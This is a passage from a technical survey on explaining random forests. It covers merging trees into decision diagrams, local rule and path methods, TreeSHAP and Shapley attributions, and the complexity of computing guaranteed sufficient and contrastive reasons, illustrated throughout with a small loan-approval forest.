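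However, the pruned tree is no longer equivalent to the forest. A few hundred training cases can't cover every combination of nine features, so an empty leaf may well receive a real case later. On Breast-Cancer, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so some test cases must have landed in parts of the tree that pruning had changed. For a lender, the applicants who land there are the unusual ones, such as someone with a very high income and very large debts. The pruned tree describes the forest's predictions for ordinary applicants well, but it can't rule out strange predictions for unusual ones.

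Vidal and colleagues leave open what purpose the empty regions serve and whether they contribute to a forest's accuracy on new cases. Their forests, with ten trees of depth three, were also much smaller than those most people use, so the results can't show how many leaves would remain after pruning in a forest of 500 deep trees.

### Adding decision diagrams

In *Algebraic aggregation of random forests*, Gossen and Steffen (2021) merged far larger forests by using decision diagrams, which share subtrees, instead of trees.

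The method first puts all the forest's tests in a fixed order, for instance the income tests from lowest to highest and then the debt tests. It then turns each tree into a diagram whose paths all follow this order. If the tests are independent of each other, each function has exactly one smallest diagram for a given order. A different order can give a much larger or smaller diagram, and programs look for a good order by trial and error.

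The next step is to add the diagrams together. In the loan forest, each leaf of a tree's diagram holds (1, 0) for a vote to approve or (0, 1) for a vote to refuse. Adding the diagrams for A and B produces a diagram whose leaves hold totals such as (2, 0) or (1, 1). After C's diagram is added, the applicant with income 45 and debt 15 reaches a leaf that holds (2, 1).

Then the program replaces each total with the winner. Both (3, 0) and (2, 1) become "approve", so the program removes any test that only separated those two totals. It must add all the trees before this step. If one group of three trees favors approval by 2 to 1 and another favors refusal by 3 to 0, refusal wins 4 to 2, but counting only each group's winner would give a draw.

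The last step is to remove contradictory paths. The addition treats "income at most 30" and "income above 40" as unrelated, so the diagram contains a path for applicants whose income is both at most 30 and above 40. Tree A would refuse such an applicant and tree C would approve, so the diagram goes on to test debt to determine tree B's vote. To remove these contradictions, the program follows each path from the top and skips every test that earlier answers have already settled.

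Gossen and Steffen illustrate the steps with three trees, about 40 nodes in total, that identify iris species from the size of their petals and sepals. A diagram that records how each tree voted has 108 nodes, and one that records only the vote totals has 79. Keeping only the winning species reduces it to 64 nodes, and removing contradictory paths reduces it to 50, so at this scale the merged diagram is still larger than the forest.

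### Thousands of trees in a few thousand nodes

The picture changes with more trees. Gossen and Steffen merged forests of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trees on six well-known data sets.

| Data set | Forest nodes, 10,000 trees | Diagram nodes, 100 trees | Diagram nodes, 1,000 trees | Diagram nodes, 10,000 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance Scale | 2,158,330 | 137 | 139 | 144 |
| Breast Cancer | 5,494,682 | 3,501 | 3,647 | 3,760 |
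| Iris | 135,952 | 722 | 1,458 | 1,267 |
| Lenses | 136,986 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 5,670,532 | 1,563 | 1,593 | 1,529 |
| Vote | 988,358 | 1,337 | 1,168 | 1,148 |

On the Breast Cancer dataset, the largest forest had 10,000 trees and 5.49 million nodes, while its diagram had 3,760 nodes. The number of steps per prediction fell from about 130,000 to 18. Gossen and Steffen count one step for each test and one for reading each tree's vote, so an average tree in this forest took about 12 tests. The diagram needs about one and a half times as many to give the combined prediction of all the trees.

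When the forests grew from 1,000 to 10,000 trees, the diagrams barely changed in size, and three of them shrank. We would expect this if a forest's predictions settle as it grows. For these data sets, the number of trees is a poor measure of how much there is to understand.

Producing these small diagrams requires removing contradictory paths after each addition, because the intermediate diagrams can be far larger than the final one. In *Large Random Forests*, an earlier account of the method, Gossen and Steffen (2019) report that it would hardly scale beyond 100 trees without this step.

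The 3,760 nodes here are not directly comparable with the 2,279 leaves that Vidal and colleagues found for their Breast-Cancer forests. The first figure counts all the nodes of a diagram, while the second counts only the leaves of a tree. The forests also differed, with an average of about 550 nodes per tree in one study and at most 15 in the other. The data sets may also differ. Vidal and colleagues used one with 683 cases and nine features, but Gossen and Steffen give only the name "Breast Cancer" and the public repository it came from, which has several data sets on breast cancer.

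The more serious limitation is that these data sets are small and simple. Iris has 150 flowers and four features. In Tic-Tac-Toe, each feature is a square that can hold only a cross, a nought or nothing. With so few possible values, adding trees to the forest soon stops adding new tests. Gossen and Steffen warn that a large number of different tests may make the diagrams grow exponentially, and later experiments confirmed this.

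### Fifteen trees in nine million nodes

In 2025, Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen presented a faster way to merge a forest in *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*. They went back to stacking the trees, as in the first attempt at the loan forest, and added several ways to avoid unnecessary work:

- The program skips tests that the path has already settled, and stores identical subtrees only once.
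- It stops as soon as the leading answer has too many votes for any other to catch up.
- It can also look ahead at trees it has not reached yet. When income is at most 30, for example, tree C's vote is already certain, so the program can stop right after tree A.
- At each leaf, it continues with whichever remaining tree has the fewest leaves still within reach.

Looking ahead takes time, so the program does it only when one answer has received at least 70% of the votes so far. Once half the trees are done, it switches to the simpler check of whether the leading answer can still lose.

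Murtovi and colleagues compared this method with an improved version of Gossen and Steffen's on 19 data sets, using forests of 15 to 100 trees with a maximum depth of four. The new method was 13.6 times faster on average. For a forest of 100 trees on the ecoli data, which has five classes, it cut the time from 55 minutes to 20 seconds. But the fastest version's results had about three times as many nodes on average.

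The sizes of the diagrams in this comparison look nothing like those of 2021.

| Data set | Features | Trees | Forest nodes | Different tests | Diagram nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xd6 | 9 | 100 | 2,904 | 9 | 46 |
| iris | 4 | 100 | 1,200 | 94 | 1,802 |
| ring | 20 | 25 | 625 | 287 | 190,706 |
| phoneme | 5 | 100 | 2,836 | 957 | 1,410,646 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 399 | 152 | 9,124,186 |
| twonorm | 20 | 15 | 465 | 225 | 9,286,188 |

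The twonorm forest has only 15 shallow trees, but its merged diagram has over nine million nodes, about 20,000 times as many as the forest. At the other extreme, a forest of 100 trees on the xd6 data merges into a diagram with 46 nodes. That data set has nine features and the forest uses one test for each, so the diagram has to cover only 512 combinations of answers.

The number of trees doesn't explain these differences. The number of different tests and the number of features matter more, as the formula for counting cells would suggest. But they don't fully explain the differences either, because the ring forest has more trees and tests than the twonorm forest and as many features, yet its diagram is about 50 times smaller. Size also depends on how often different paths lead to the same remaining question, since those paths can then share the rest of the diagram.

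The ring data show how much sharing identical parts can reduce size. This was the only case in the comparison where the new method was slower than the old one, taking 57 minutes instead of two and a half. Its result had 107 million nodes, 561 times as many as the diagram. Murtovi and colleagues think the diagram is smaller because its fixed order of tests creates more identical parts to share. Their own method lets the order vary from branch to branch, which helps it stop early but leaves fewer identical parts.

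None of these forests is large compared with those used in practice. A lender's forest of 500 deep trees on 20 numerical features would contain far more distinct tests than any forest in the table. The experiments don't rule out that such a forest would merge into a tree or diagram of manageable size, but given the twonorm result, a lender probably couldn't count on it.

### Reading a merged diagram

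Even when merging succeeds, the result may be too large to read. Gossen and Steffen consider their diagrams as easy to understand as ordinary decision trees. That seems fair for the 11-node diagram for the Lenses data, but hard to defend for the 3,760-node diagram for Breast Cancer.

Two years later, Steffen's own group gave a more sober view in *Forest GUMP* (Murtovi, Bainczyk and colleagues, 2023), which describes a web application that lets people without training in machine learning merge a forest and view the result. A user uploads a data set or picks one of six examples, chooses the number of trees, and sees the merged diagram. The user can then enter a case, and the program highlights its path. In one demonstration, 20 trees for the iris data, with a total of 284 nodes, became a diagram with 310 nodes. Murtovi and colleagues admit that this diagram, whose longest path has 19 tests,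 is "still frightening".

They also found that changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, changed the size of the merged diagram from 138 nodes to as many as 519. The larger diagrams did not necessarily predict better. The structure of any one diagram is therefore partly a result of the random choices in a single training run.

The application offers a smaller diagram that covers one class at a time. For example, it can show only whether the forest identifies a flower as *Iris setosa*, without separating the other two species. In the demonstration, this reduced the diagram from 310 nodes to 10. For one flower, the path fell from nine tests to five, and removing redundant tests left two.

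This helps only when there are more than two classes. A lender's forest has only two, approved and refused, so a diagram of who gets refused is the same as the diagram of the whole model. The size of the reduction also depends on the class. *Iris setosa* needs so few tests because it is easy to tell apart from the other two species.

### Questions a program can answer instead

A diagram that is too large for a person to read can still be useful, because a program can search all of it. Forest GUMP supports two kinds of search.

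The user can ask whether a condition guarantees a certain result, such as whether an income above 50 guarantees approval in the loan forest. The program treats the condition as a test already passed at the top of the diagram and removes every path that contradicts it. If all the remaining leaves are approvals, the guarantee holds for every applicant with an income above 50, including those unlike anyone in the training data. If not, any path to a refusal gives a counterexample. In the demonstration, the program proved that a small forest never classifies a flower as *Iris virginica* if its petals are shorter than 5.3 and narrower than 1.67.

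The user can also compare two forests. The program combines their diagrams into one whose paths end in "agree" or "disagree", and again removes the contradictory paths. If only "agree" is left, the forests are equivalent. Otherwise the diagram shows exactly where they differ. A lender that retrains its model every month could use this to find which applicants would now get a different answer, without having to understand either model as a whole.

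Both searches answer questions about the whole model that no list of individual predictions could settle, and neither requires anyone to read the diagram. But somebody has to think of the question first. With only the search tool, a person would have to suspect that debt stops mattering above an income of 50 before checking it, while anyone reading the four-line loan policy would notice it. The searches also need the merged diagram, which becomes difficult to build for forests with many different tests.

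The logic circuits of Ji and Darwiche avoid much of that difficulty. With the same 19 data sets, tree counts and depth as the 2025 comparison, each forest took at most 7.1 seconds to convert. A forest of 15 trees for the twonorm data set became circuits with 835 nodes in total, compared with 9.3 million in the diagram. Ji and Darwiche also converted forests of 1,000 trees. The largest result had 3.8 million nodes and took a little over five minutes to produce.

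These circuits are exact, but they mostly reproduce the forest's vote counting, so they are no easier to read than the forest. Much of the growth returned when Ji and Darwiche converted them into the form they needed for finding reasons quickly. For a forest of 25 trees on the wine data, the average circuit for one class had 1,576 nodes, while the converted version had 2.6 million and took 53 minutes to build. For twonorm, they converted a forest of only ten trees, and the result still had about 195,000 nodes per class.

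## How can one prediction be traced through hundreds of trees?

The most direct way to explain a prediction is to list every test that led to it, but the list can run to thousands of tests. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained boosted ensembles on three medical data sets. The model that predicted the length of hospital procedures had 530 trees up to ten levels deep, so a prediction could take up to 5,300 tests. The model that predicted deaths had 6,765 trees up to four levels deep, so a prediction could take up to 27,060.

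Each step of this trace is simple, but reading 5,000 tests at five seconds each takes about seven hours. The resulting list gives every test the same weight. Lundberg and colleagues call such a list "unhelpful" for most models, especially those with many trees.

Many of the 5,000 tests are redundant. If the forest uses 20 features, it tests each one 250 times on average, and an applicant who passes "income above 40" also passes "income above 30". Only the tightest lower and upper limits on each feature matter, so the tests reduce to at most 40 limits. Any applicant within those limits follows the same path through each tree and gets the same prediction.

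For the loan applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 15, the five tests together require an income above 40 and up to 50, and a debt above 10 and up to 20. These limits guarantee the loan, but they are narrower than necessary, since the applicant would also get it with a debt of 5. Each tree may tighten the limits further, so with hundreds of trees they can become very narrow. If the forest can be merged into one tree, a path through that tree avoids some of this narrowing.

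### Keeping just enough trees

A majority vote doesn't need every tree that voted for the winner. If 89 of 100 trees approve an applicant, any 51 of them are enough to secure the loan, and an explanation can ignore the other 49 trees. Mollas, Bassiliades and colleagues (2019), in *LionForests*, used this to turn a forest's prediction into a single rule with one range per feature. Their method has to choose which 51 paths to keep, and it prefers paths that share a small set of features:

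- It looks at which features tend to appear on the same paths, and adds features to a permitted list until enough paths use only those features.
- If too many features remain, it groups similar paths and keeps the largest groups.
- It drops any surplus paths at random.
- For each feature, it takes the range that all the remaining paths have in common.

For the loan applicant, the method drops tree B and produces the same short explanation as before, that income is above 40 and debt is at most 20.

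With more than two classes, the method can drop fewer trees. Suppose 45 trees vote for red, 35 for blue and 20 for green. If the rule ignored ten of the green trees, all ten could switch to blue and tie it with red, so the rule has to cover 91 of the 100 paths.

Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2021), in *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests*, extended the method to several classes and to numerical predictions. They call a rule conclusive if the prediction stays the same as long as the features in the rule stay within their ranges, whatever values the other features take. In one example from US census data, a forest of 1,000 trees predicted that a man earned more than $50,000. The full set of limits had 11 conditions, which the method cut to four: he was married, his age was between 31.5 and 49.5, his capital gain was between 5,119 and 5,316.5, and his census weight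 was between about 108,000 and 380,000. The census weight is a statistical weight for how many people his record represents. It seems a poor reason to predict a high income, but the forest does test it, which is useful for a developer to know.

LionForests rules are long and apply to few other cases. On eight data sets, they had 7.66 conditions on average and covered 1.26% of cases. Anchors, a rival method that works with any model, produced rules with 3.49 conditions that covered 14.8%. The Anchors rules were shorter partly because they left out conditions that mattered. For one banknote, the Anchors rule was that a variance above 0.42 meant a fake. When Mollas and colleagues changed a different measurement of the same banknote, the forest's prediction changed to real. The LionForests rule had included a limit on that measurement.

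The LionForests guarantee has a gap for categorical features. The rule for the man in the census data doesn't mention his native country, yet the accompanying chart lists Mexico and "South" as countries that might change the prediction. Someone who read only the rule would wrongly conclude that his country could not change the prediction.

### Picking representative trees

Bellatrex (Dedja, Nakano and colleagues, 2022) shows the reader one to three of the forest's own paths. It first keeps the 20, 50 or 80 trees whose predictions for this case are closest to the forest's. It then describes each tree's path by the features it tests, giving more weight to tests near the root, and can compress these descriptions into a few dimensions. Finally, it sorts the paths into one to three clusters and shows the path nearest the center of each. The average of these paths' predictions, weighted by cluster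 size, approximates the forest's prediction. The method tries different settings for each case and keeps those that give the closest approximation.

On 24 data sets with two classes, Bellatrex represented forests of 100 trees with an average of 1.7 paths and 8.6 tests per case. Dedja and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Bellatrex scored 0.847, the full forests 0.855 and single trees 0.778. Small forests with one tree for each path Bellatrex used scored 0.758, so choosing the trees separately for each case made a large difference. Bellatrex did less well when each case could have several labels, scoring 0.789 against the forests' 0.847 and using an average of 63 tests.

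Bellatrex has the forest's answer before it chooses the paths, so the close match in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. A path can also lead to the right answer but omit conditions that affect it. For the loan applicant, Bellatrex could pick tree C's path, "income above 40: approve", which agrees with the forest here. But the forest would refuse someone with the same income and a debt of 25. Bellatrex offers no guarantee like that of LionForests, and its paths are best read as examples of how the forest reached its answer.

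### Crediting each test

Another approach gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. The simplest method, which Ando Saabas proposed, follows the path and credits each test with the change in the average prediction. If all 12 cells of the loan forest are equally likely, tree A votes to approve half of all applicants. It votes to approve two thirds of those with incomes above 30, so the income test gets a credit of +1/6. The debt test then raises the average from two thirds to 1 and gets a credit of +1/3. The credits from all the trees add up to the difference between the applicant's number of votes and the average.

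However, the credit each feature gets depends on the order of the tests. Tree B approves if debt is at most 10 or income is above 50, and it can test either feature first without changing its vote on any applicant. If it tests debt first, the three trees together give income +5/12 and debt +1/12. If it tests income first, they give income +1/2 and debt 0.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that this can make the credits misleading. Suppose a tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, a tree that tests fever first gives fever +20 and cough +40, even though the two symptoms affect the prediction equally. Now suppose the model changes so that a cough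 always adds a further 10 to the risk, and the tree tests cough first. Cough matters more than before, but its credit falls from 40 to 25.

They also asked 34 people without special training to divide the first model's 60-point increase between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split.

With many trees, the different orders partly average out. Lundberg and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that the bias disappears in an infinite ensemble of completely random, fully grown trees on yes-or-no features. Real ensembles are finite and their splits depend on the data, so some bias can remain.

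### Averaging over every order

Shapley attributions remove the dependence on the order of the tests by averaging over every order in which the features could become known. If $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the features in the set *S* are known, the attribution for feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where *N* is the set of all *M* features. The bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature *i* becomes known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before it.

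Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties, which *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains with the example of paying employees. The payments add up to the total. Someone who never contributes gets nothing, and two people who contribute equally get the same. Someone who works for two companies earns the sum of what each would pay separately. In the fever example, the rule gives each symptom +30. After the change, cough rises to +35 and fever stays at +30.

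The loan forest has only 12 cells, so we can work out the attributions by hand. The table shows the number of approving votes in each cell, and two votes are enough for a loan.

| Income | Debt at most 10 | Debt above 10, up to 20 | Debt above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 30, up to 40 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 40, up to 50 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Above 50 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If all cells are equally likely, the average is 1.5 votes, which is the baseline. Learning that the applicant's income is 45 raises the average to 2, and then learning that the debt is 15 leaves it there. In the other order, learning the debt leaves the average at 1.5, and then learning the income raises it to 2. Income therefore gets +0.5 and debt gets 0, and the applicant's two votes are the sum 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.

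### Handling one tree at a time

Using the formula directly is impractical for most forests because the number of sets *S* doubles with each added feature, reaching over a million with 20 features. TreeSHAP, an algorithm Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids going through every set in two steps.

It first uses the property about working for two companies. When the model's output is a sum over trees, every change in that sum is the total of the changes in the individual trees. The algorithm can therefore explain each tree separately and add up the results, without ever considering how the trees' thresholds overlap. For the loan applicant, this gives:

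| Tree | Baseline | Income | Debt | Applicant's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | +5/24 | +7/24 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | −5/24 | −7/24 | 0 |
| C | 1/2 | +1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | +1/2 | 0 | 2 |

A slow method goes through every possible set of known features in each tree. It follows the applicant's branch when the tree tests a known feature. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. This takes time on the order of $TL2^M$ for *T* trees with at most *L* leaves each and *M* features.

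TreeSHAP instead walks down each tree once and tracks all the sets together. A set's weight in the formula depends only on its size, so at each node the algorithm records what proportion of the sets of each size would reach it. A path tests at most *D* different features, where *D* is the depth of the tree, so the algorithm credits at most *D* features at each leaf and tracks about *D* sizes. The total time is therefore on the order of $TLD^2$. For 500 trees with 1,024 leaves, ten levels and 20 features, that is about 51 million basic steps instead of 540 billion. In the 2018 experiments, explaining one prediction of 1,000 trees with ten levels and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

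### Two ways to leave a feature out

To calculate $v(S)$, we must decide what the model would predict without knowing some of the features. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, described above, follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from a reference set of other people, runs the model on each resulting combination, and averages the predictions.

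When income and debt are unrelated, as in the 12 equally likely cells, both versions give the same answer for the loan forest. They can differ when features are correlated, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. Suppose the training data and the reference set are the same ten applicants:

- five have incomes of at most 30 and debts of at most 20
- one has an income above 30 and a debt of at most 20
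- four have incomes above 30 and debts above 20

Tree A approves one of the ten, so the baseline is 0.1. It approves our applicant, which leaves 0.9 to divide between income and debt.

If only the applicant's income is known, the path-dependent version averages over the five people with incomes above 30. One of them has low enough debt to be approved, so the average is 0.2. The interventional version sets all ten people's incomes to 45 and leaves their debts unchanged. Six are then approved, so the average is 0.6.

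Tree A could also test debt first and income second without changing a single decision. The table shows what happens to the attributions.

| Version | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income tested first | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| Path-dependent, debt tested first | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| Interventional, either order | +0.50 | +0.40 |

Under the path-dependent version, the applicant's debt can thus appear to matter twice as much as income, or income almost three times as much as debt, depending on the tree's layout. Averaging over every order does not completely remove this effect, because the layout still determines how the method fills in missing features. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge that the path-dependent version can explain equivalent trees differently, but say it remains the more widely used of the two because it is efficient. People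 who call TreeSHAP "exact" mean that it computes the formula exactly for a given way of filling in missing features.

The interventional version depends only on the model's predictions and the reference set. With a single reference person, it can explain, for example, why the model gives patient A a higher risk of stroke than patient B. A hybrid of the two patients reaches a given leaf only if certain features come from A and certain others from B, so the algorithm can divide the credit using only the number of features in each group. Laberge and Pequignot proved that this shortcut is correct. In tree A, compare our applicant with someone who has an income of 25 and a debt of 25. A hybrid is approved only if it has both of the applicant's values, so each feature gets half the credit.

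The algorithm has to repeat this for every person in the reference set, which can be slow. It also ignores correlations between features when it builds the hybrids, so some can be impossible, such as a pregnant man. The attributions then depend partly on how the forest treats cases that can't exist. I think this method is still the better choice for anyone who wants to know about the model itself, as long as they know who is in the reference set.

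### Faster and more stable versions

Researchers have sped up TreeSHAP repeatedly, but some of the faster methods have drawbacks. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) presents Woodelf, a method that reduces the $D^2$ in the running time to $D$. But Woodelf needs a preparation step that grows exponentially with depth, so Wettenstein and colleagues consider it impractical for deep trees. They also report that Linear TreeSHAP, an earlier fast method, suffers from rounding errors. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes the first version of Linear TreeSHAP as even less stable.

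The original TreeSHAP has this problem too. On a data set of clothing images, Wettenstein and colleagues found that it became unstable when trees were more than 32 levels deep, so the attributions no longer added up to the difference being divided. In their replacement, every other feature is known with probability *p*, and a feature's average effect is calculated and then averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. For income in tree A, with the 12 cells equally likely, the effect is 1/6 if debt is unknown and 1/4 if it is known. The average effect for a given *p* is therefore $1/6 + p/12$, which averages 5/24 over all *p*, the same as in the table of the three trees. With more features the expression becomes a longer polynomial, but eight fixed values of *p* were enough to calculate its average to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

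In 12 tests on ordinary processors, the new method was 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP, and it remained stable on the deep trees. The developers of XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, have merged it into their code. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports running 15 to 30 times as fast as the standard implementation on ensembles with trees up to 100 levels deep. These advances make computing the attributions faster and more reliable, but the path-dependent version still gives different answers for equivalent trees.

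### Explaining the votes or the decision

The attributions so far explain the number of approving votes for the loan applicant. The applicant is more likely to ask about the decision, which has different attributions. If each approved cell counts as 1 and each refused cell as 0, the baseline is 1/2, because six of the 12 cells are approved.

If we learn the income first, the average rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and learning the debt raises it to 1. If we learn the debt first, the average stays at 1/2, and learning the income raises it to 1. Income therefore gets the average of its two increases, 1/6 and 1/2, which is +1/3. Debt gets the average of 1/3 and 0, which is +1/6.

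TreeSHAP explains the vote count rather than the majority decision, because votes add up across trees and the decision doesn't. Likewise, when a forest averages probabilities and approves anyone above one half, TreeSHAP can quickly divide the average probability among the input features, but not the resulting yes or no.

In the table of the three trees, a debt of 15 helped the applicant in tree A and hurt them by the same amount in tree B, so its attribution for the votes is zero. But approval required A's vote and not B's. The help therefore affected the decision in a way the harm didn't, and only the attribution for the decision reflects this.

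The zero in "income +0.5, debt 0" is correct, but it means only that people with debts between 10 and 20 get an average number of votes, and that those with an income of 45 get the average for that income. An applicant who saw it would probably conclude that debt had played no part and that borrowing another 10 before applying would have been safe. That would have raised their debt to 25 and lost them tree A's vote and the loan.

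## How hard is it to compute an explanation that is guaranteed to be correct?

An applicant who sees "income +0.5, debt 0" can't tell which changes would be safe. A logical explanation can show this because it is a claim about every possible applicant, such as "anyone with an income above 40 and a debt of at most 20 gets the loan". The claim is either true or false, and a program can try to prove it. How long the proof takes depends on the model and the kind of claim.

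### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever the applicant's other features are. In the merged tree, the applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 15 passes three tests: income above 40, income at most 50, and debt at most 20. The upper limit on income is unnecessary, because nobody loses the loan by earning more. "Income above 40 and debt at most 20" is therefore sufficient, but neither fact is sufficient alone. If the applicant borrowed another 10, their debt would rise to 25, and this reason would no longer guarantee the loan.

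Even in a single tree, the path to a decision can be longer than the reason for it. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* that there is no limit to how much longer it can be.

Some applicants have several sufficient reasons. With an income of 60 and a debt of 5, any of these would do:

- income above 50
- income above 40 and debt at most 20
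- income above 30 and debt at most 10

None of these reasons contains an unnecessary fact, but "income above 50" is the shortest. Finding the shortest reason is usually much harder than finding one with no unnecessary facts.

A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can alter the decision. The applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 15 would lose the loan if income fell to 38 or if debt rose to 25, so income alone and debt alone are each contrastive reasons. For the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 5, only a change in income can alter the decision. A counterfactual explanation also gives the new values, as in "with an income of 38, you would not have got the loan".

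Every sufficient reason must mention at least one feature from every contrastive reason. Otherwise, changing the features it leaves out could flip the decision while every fact in the reason stayed true. This is why the first applicant's reason must mention both income and debt, while the second applicant's can mention income alone. The link also works in the other direction, so a program that has found all the reasons of one kind can work out the other kind.

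### From a single tree to a vote

For a single tree, checking a proposed sufficient reason is easy. The program rules out every leaf whose path contradicts the reason. If all the remaining leaves give the same prediction, the reason is correct.

In a forest, the remaining leaves of each tree may disagree even though the majority never changes, so the program has to consider how the trees' votes combine. This can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, as it is for the forest that Vidal and colleagues built from a list of 3-SAT conditions. An explanation that uses no facts to support that forest's "no" is correct only if the forest answers no to every input, and deciding whether it does means solving 3-SAT. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) bases many of its hardness proofs on this connection between explaining a model and deciding whether it gives every input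 the same answer.

Complexity theory sorts such tasks into classes:

- Polynomial: the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.
- NP-complete: a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case.
- coNP-complete: a counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast way to prove in every case that there is none.
- Σ₂-complete (read "sigma-two"): even checking a proposed solution can be a coNP-complete task.
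- #P-hard (read "sharp-P"): the task is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem.

Most computer scientists believe that only the polynomial tasks can be solved quickly in every case. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single trees with ensembles that decide by majority or weighted vote.

| Task | Single tree | Voting ensemble |
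|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the fewest features whose change can flip the decision | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Count how often the decision survives when only some features stay fixed | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| Compute Shapley attributions for the decision | Polynomial | #P-hard |

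All five tasks are harder for the ensemble. The last row is consistent with TreeSHAP being fast, because TreeSHAP explains the sum of the trees' outputs rather than the decision.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a single tree because there can be many candidates. In the vote on 21 yes-or-no questions, an applicant with 21 yeses has 352,716 sufficient reasons, one for every choice of 11 yeses. They are all the same length here, but a program can't rely on that in general.

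A reason from which no fact can be removed takes far fewer checks to find. The program starts with all the known facts about the applicant and tries removing them one at a time, putting a fact back if the rest no longer guarantee the prediction. The result depends on the order of removal. For the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 5, trying to remove the debt facts first leaves "income above 50". Trying to remove "income above 50" and then "income above 40" first leaves "income above 30 and debt at most 10".

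### Smaller trees or fewer trees

Bassan and colleagues prove that making a forest's trees smaller does not make the forest easier to explain in the worst case. The trees in the 3-SAT forest are already small, and the difficulty comes from combining their votes.

Reducing the number of trees makes a guaranteed explanation easier to compute. A program can check every combination of leaves, one from each tree, and discard those that no input can reach. With *k* trees of at most *m* leaves each, there are at most $m^k$ combinations. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million, which a computer can check quickly, but 100 trees with eight leaves each can have up to $8^{100}$, which is far too many to check.

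For a fixed number of trees, every task in the table can be solved in polynomial time except finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones when explanations matter. But using only a few trees would sacrifice much of a random forest's advantage over a single tree, since most of that advantage comes from combining many trees. Even ten trees with 100 leaves each have 10^20 combinations of leaves, and both Bassan and colleagues and Ordyniak and colleagues give evidence that no method can entirely avoid this kind of growth when the trees are large.

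Ensembles of linear models are worse off still. Two linear models voting together are enough to make all of these tasks intractable.

Ordyniak and colleagues found that computing a guaranteed explanation is manageable when there are few trees and each has few leaves of one kind. A tree with three leaves for refusing applicants and 1,000 for approving them counts as small, because a program can describe all its decisions by listing the three refusals.

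They also found that small changes that alter a prediction are easy to search for in any model that makes predictions quickly. If applicants have 20 yes-or-no features, there are 210 ways to change one or two of them, and the program can check each by running it through the forest once. No such shortcut exists for sufficient reasons, even very short ones, because a sufficient reason has to hold for every applicant who shares certain facts.

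### What solvers achieve in practice

These results are about the worst case, and the forests people train may be much easier to explain. Programs called SAT solvers can often solve large logic problems quickly even though the general problem is NP-complete. In *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) used one to explain forests of 100 trees.

Their method first translates the forest into a logical formula. For each numerical feature, the formula records which interval between neighbouring thresholds the value falls into. Each path becomes a rule, such as "if income is above 40, tree C votes to approve", and another part of the formula counts the votes. The program then uses the solver to search for an applicant who shares certain features with the real one but gets a different decision. Those features are sufficient if the solver proves that no such applicant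 exists, and insufficient if it finds one. The program removes features one at a time until it can't remove any more without making the rest insufficient.

Izza and Marques-Silva tested this on 32 data sets, with trees three to eight levels deep, on an ordinary laptop. The average time per explanation was under a second for 29 of the data sets. For the karhunen data, which has 64 features and ten classes, the average was 2.8 seconds and the slowest explanation took 14.6 seconds.

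On the twonorm data, merging just 15 trees produced millions of nodes, but Izza and Marques-Silva explained single predictions of a 100-tree forest in a tenth of a second on average. The solver can ignore most of the input space because it only has to check whether one particular kind of counterexample exists.

Anchors, which doesn't guarantee correct explanations and sometimes leaves out conditions that matter, took 14 times as long on average as the method with the guarantee. Anchors doesn't use the forest's internal structure, so it has to query the forest many times.

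The length of a reason is a bigger problem than the time needed to compute it. Each time the solver finds a counterexample, the program has to keep a feature, so the number of counterexamples indicates how long the reasons were. On this basis, an average reason used about two of 21 features on thyroid data, 18 of 57 on spam data and 36 of 60 on sonar data. The solver needed less than a tenth of a second to find a reason on the sonar data, but a person would struggle to take in one that long.

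Each feature in these reasons also stands for a narrow interval. For the loan applicant, the method would return "income and debt" with the same overly narrow limits as the full list of tests, and finding the unnecessary limits would take further work.

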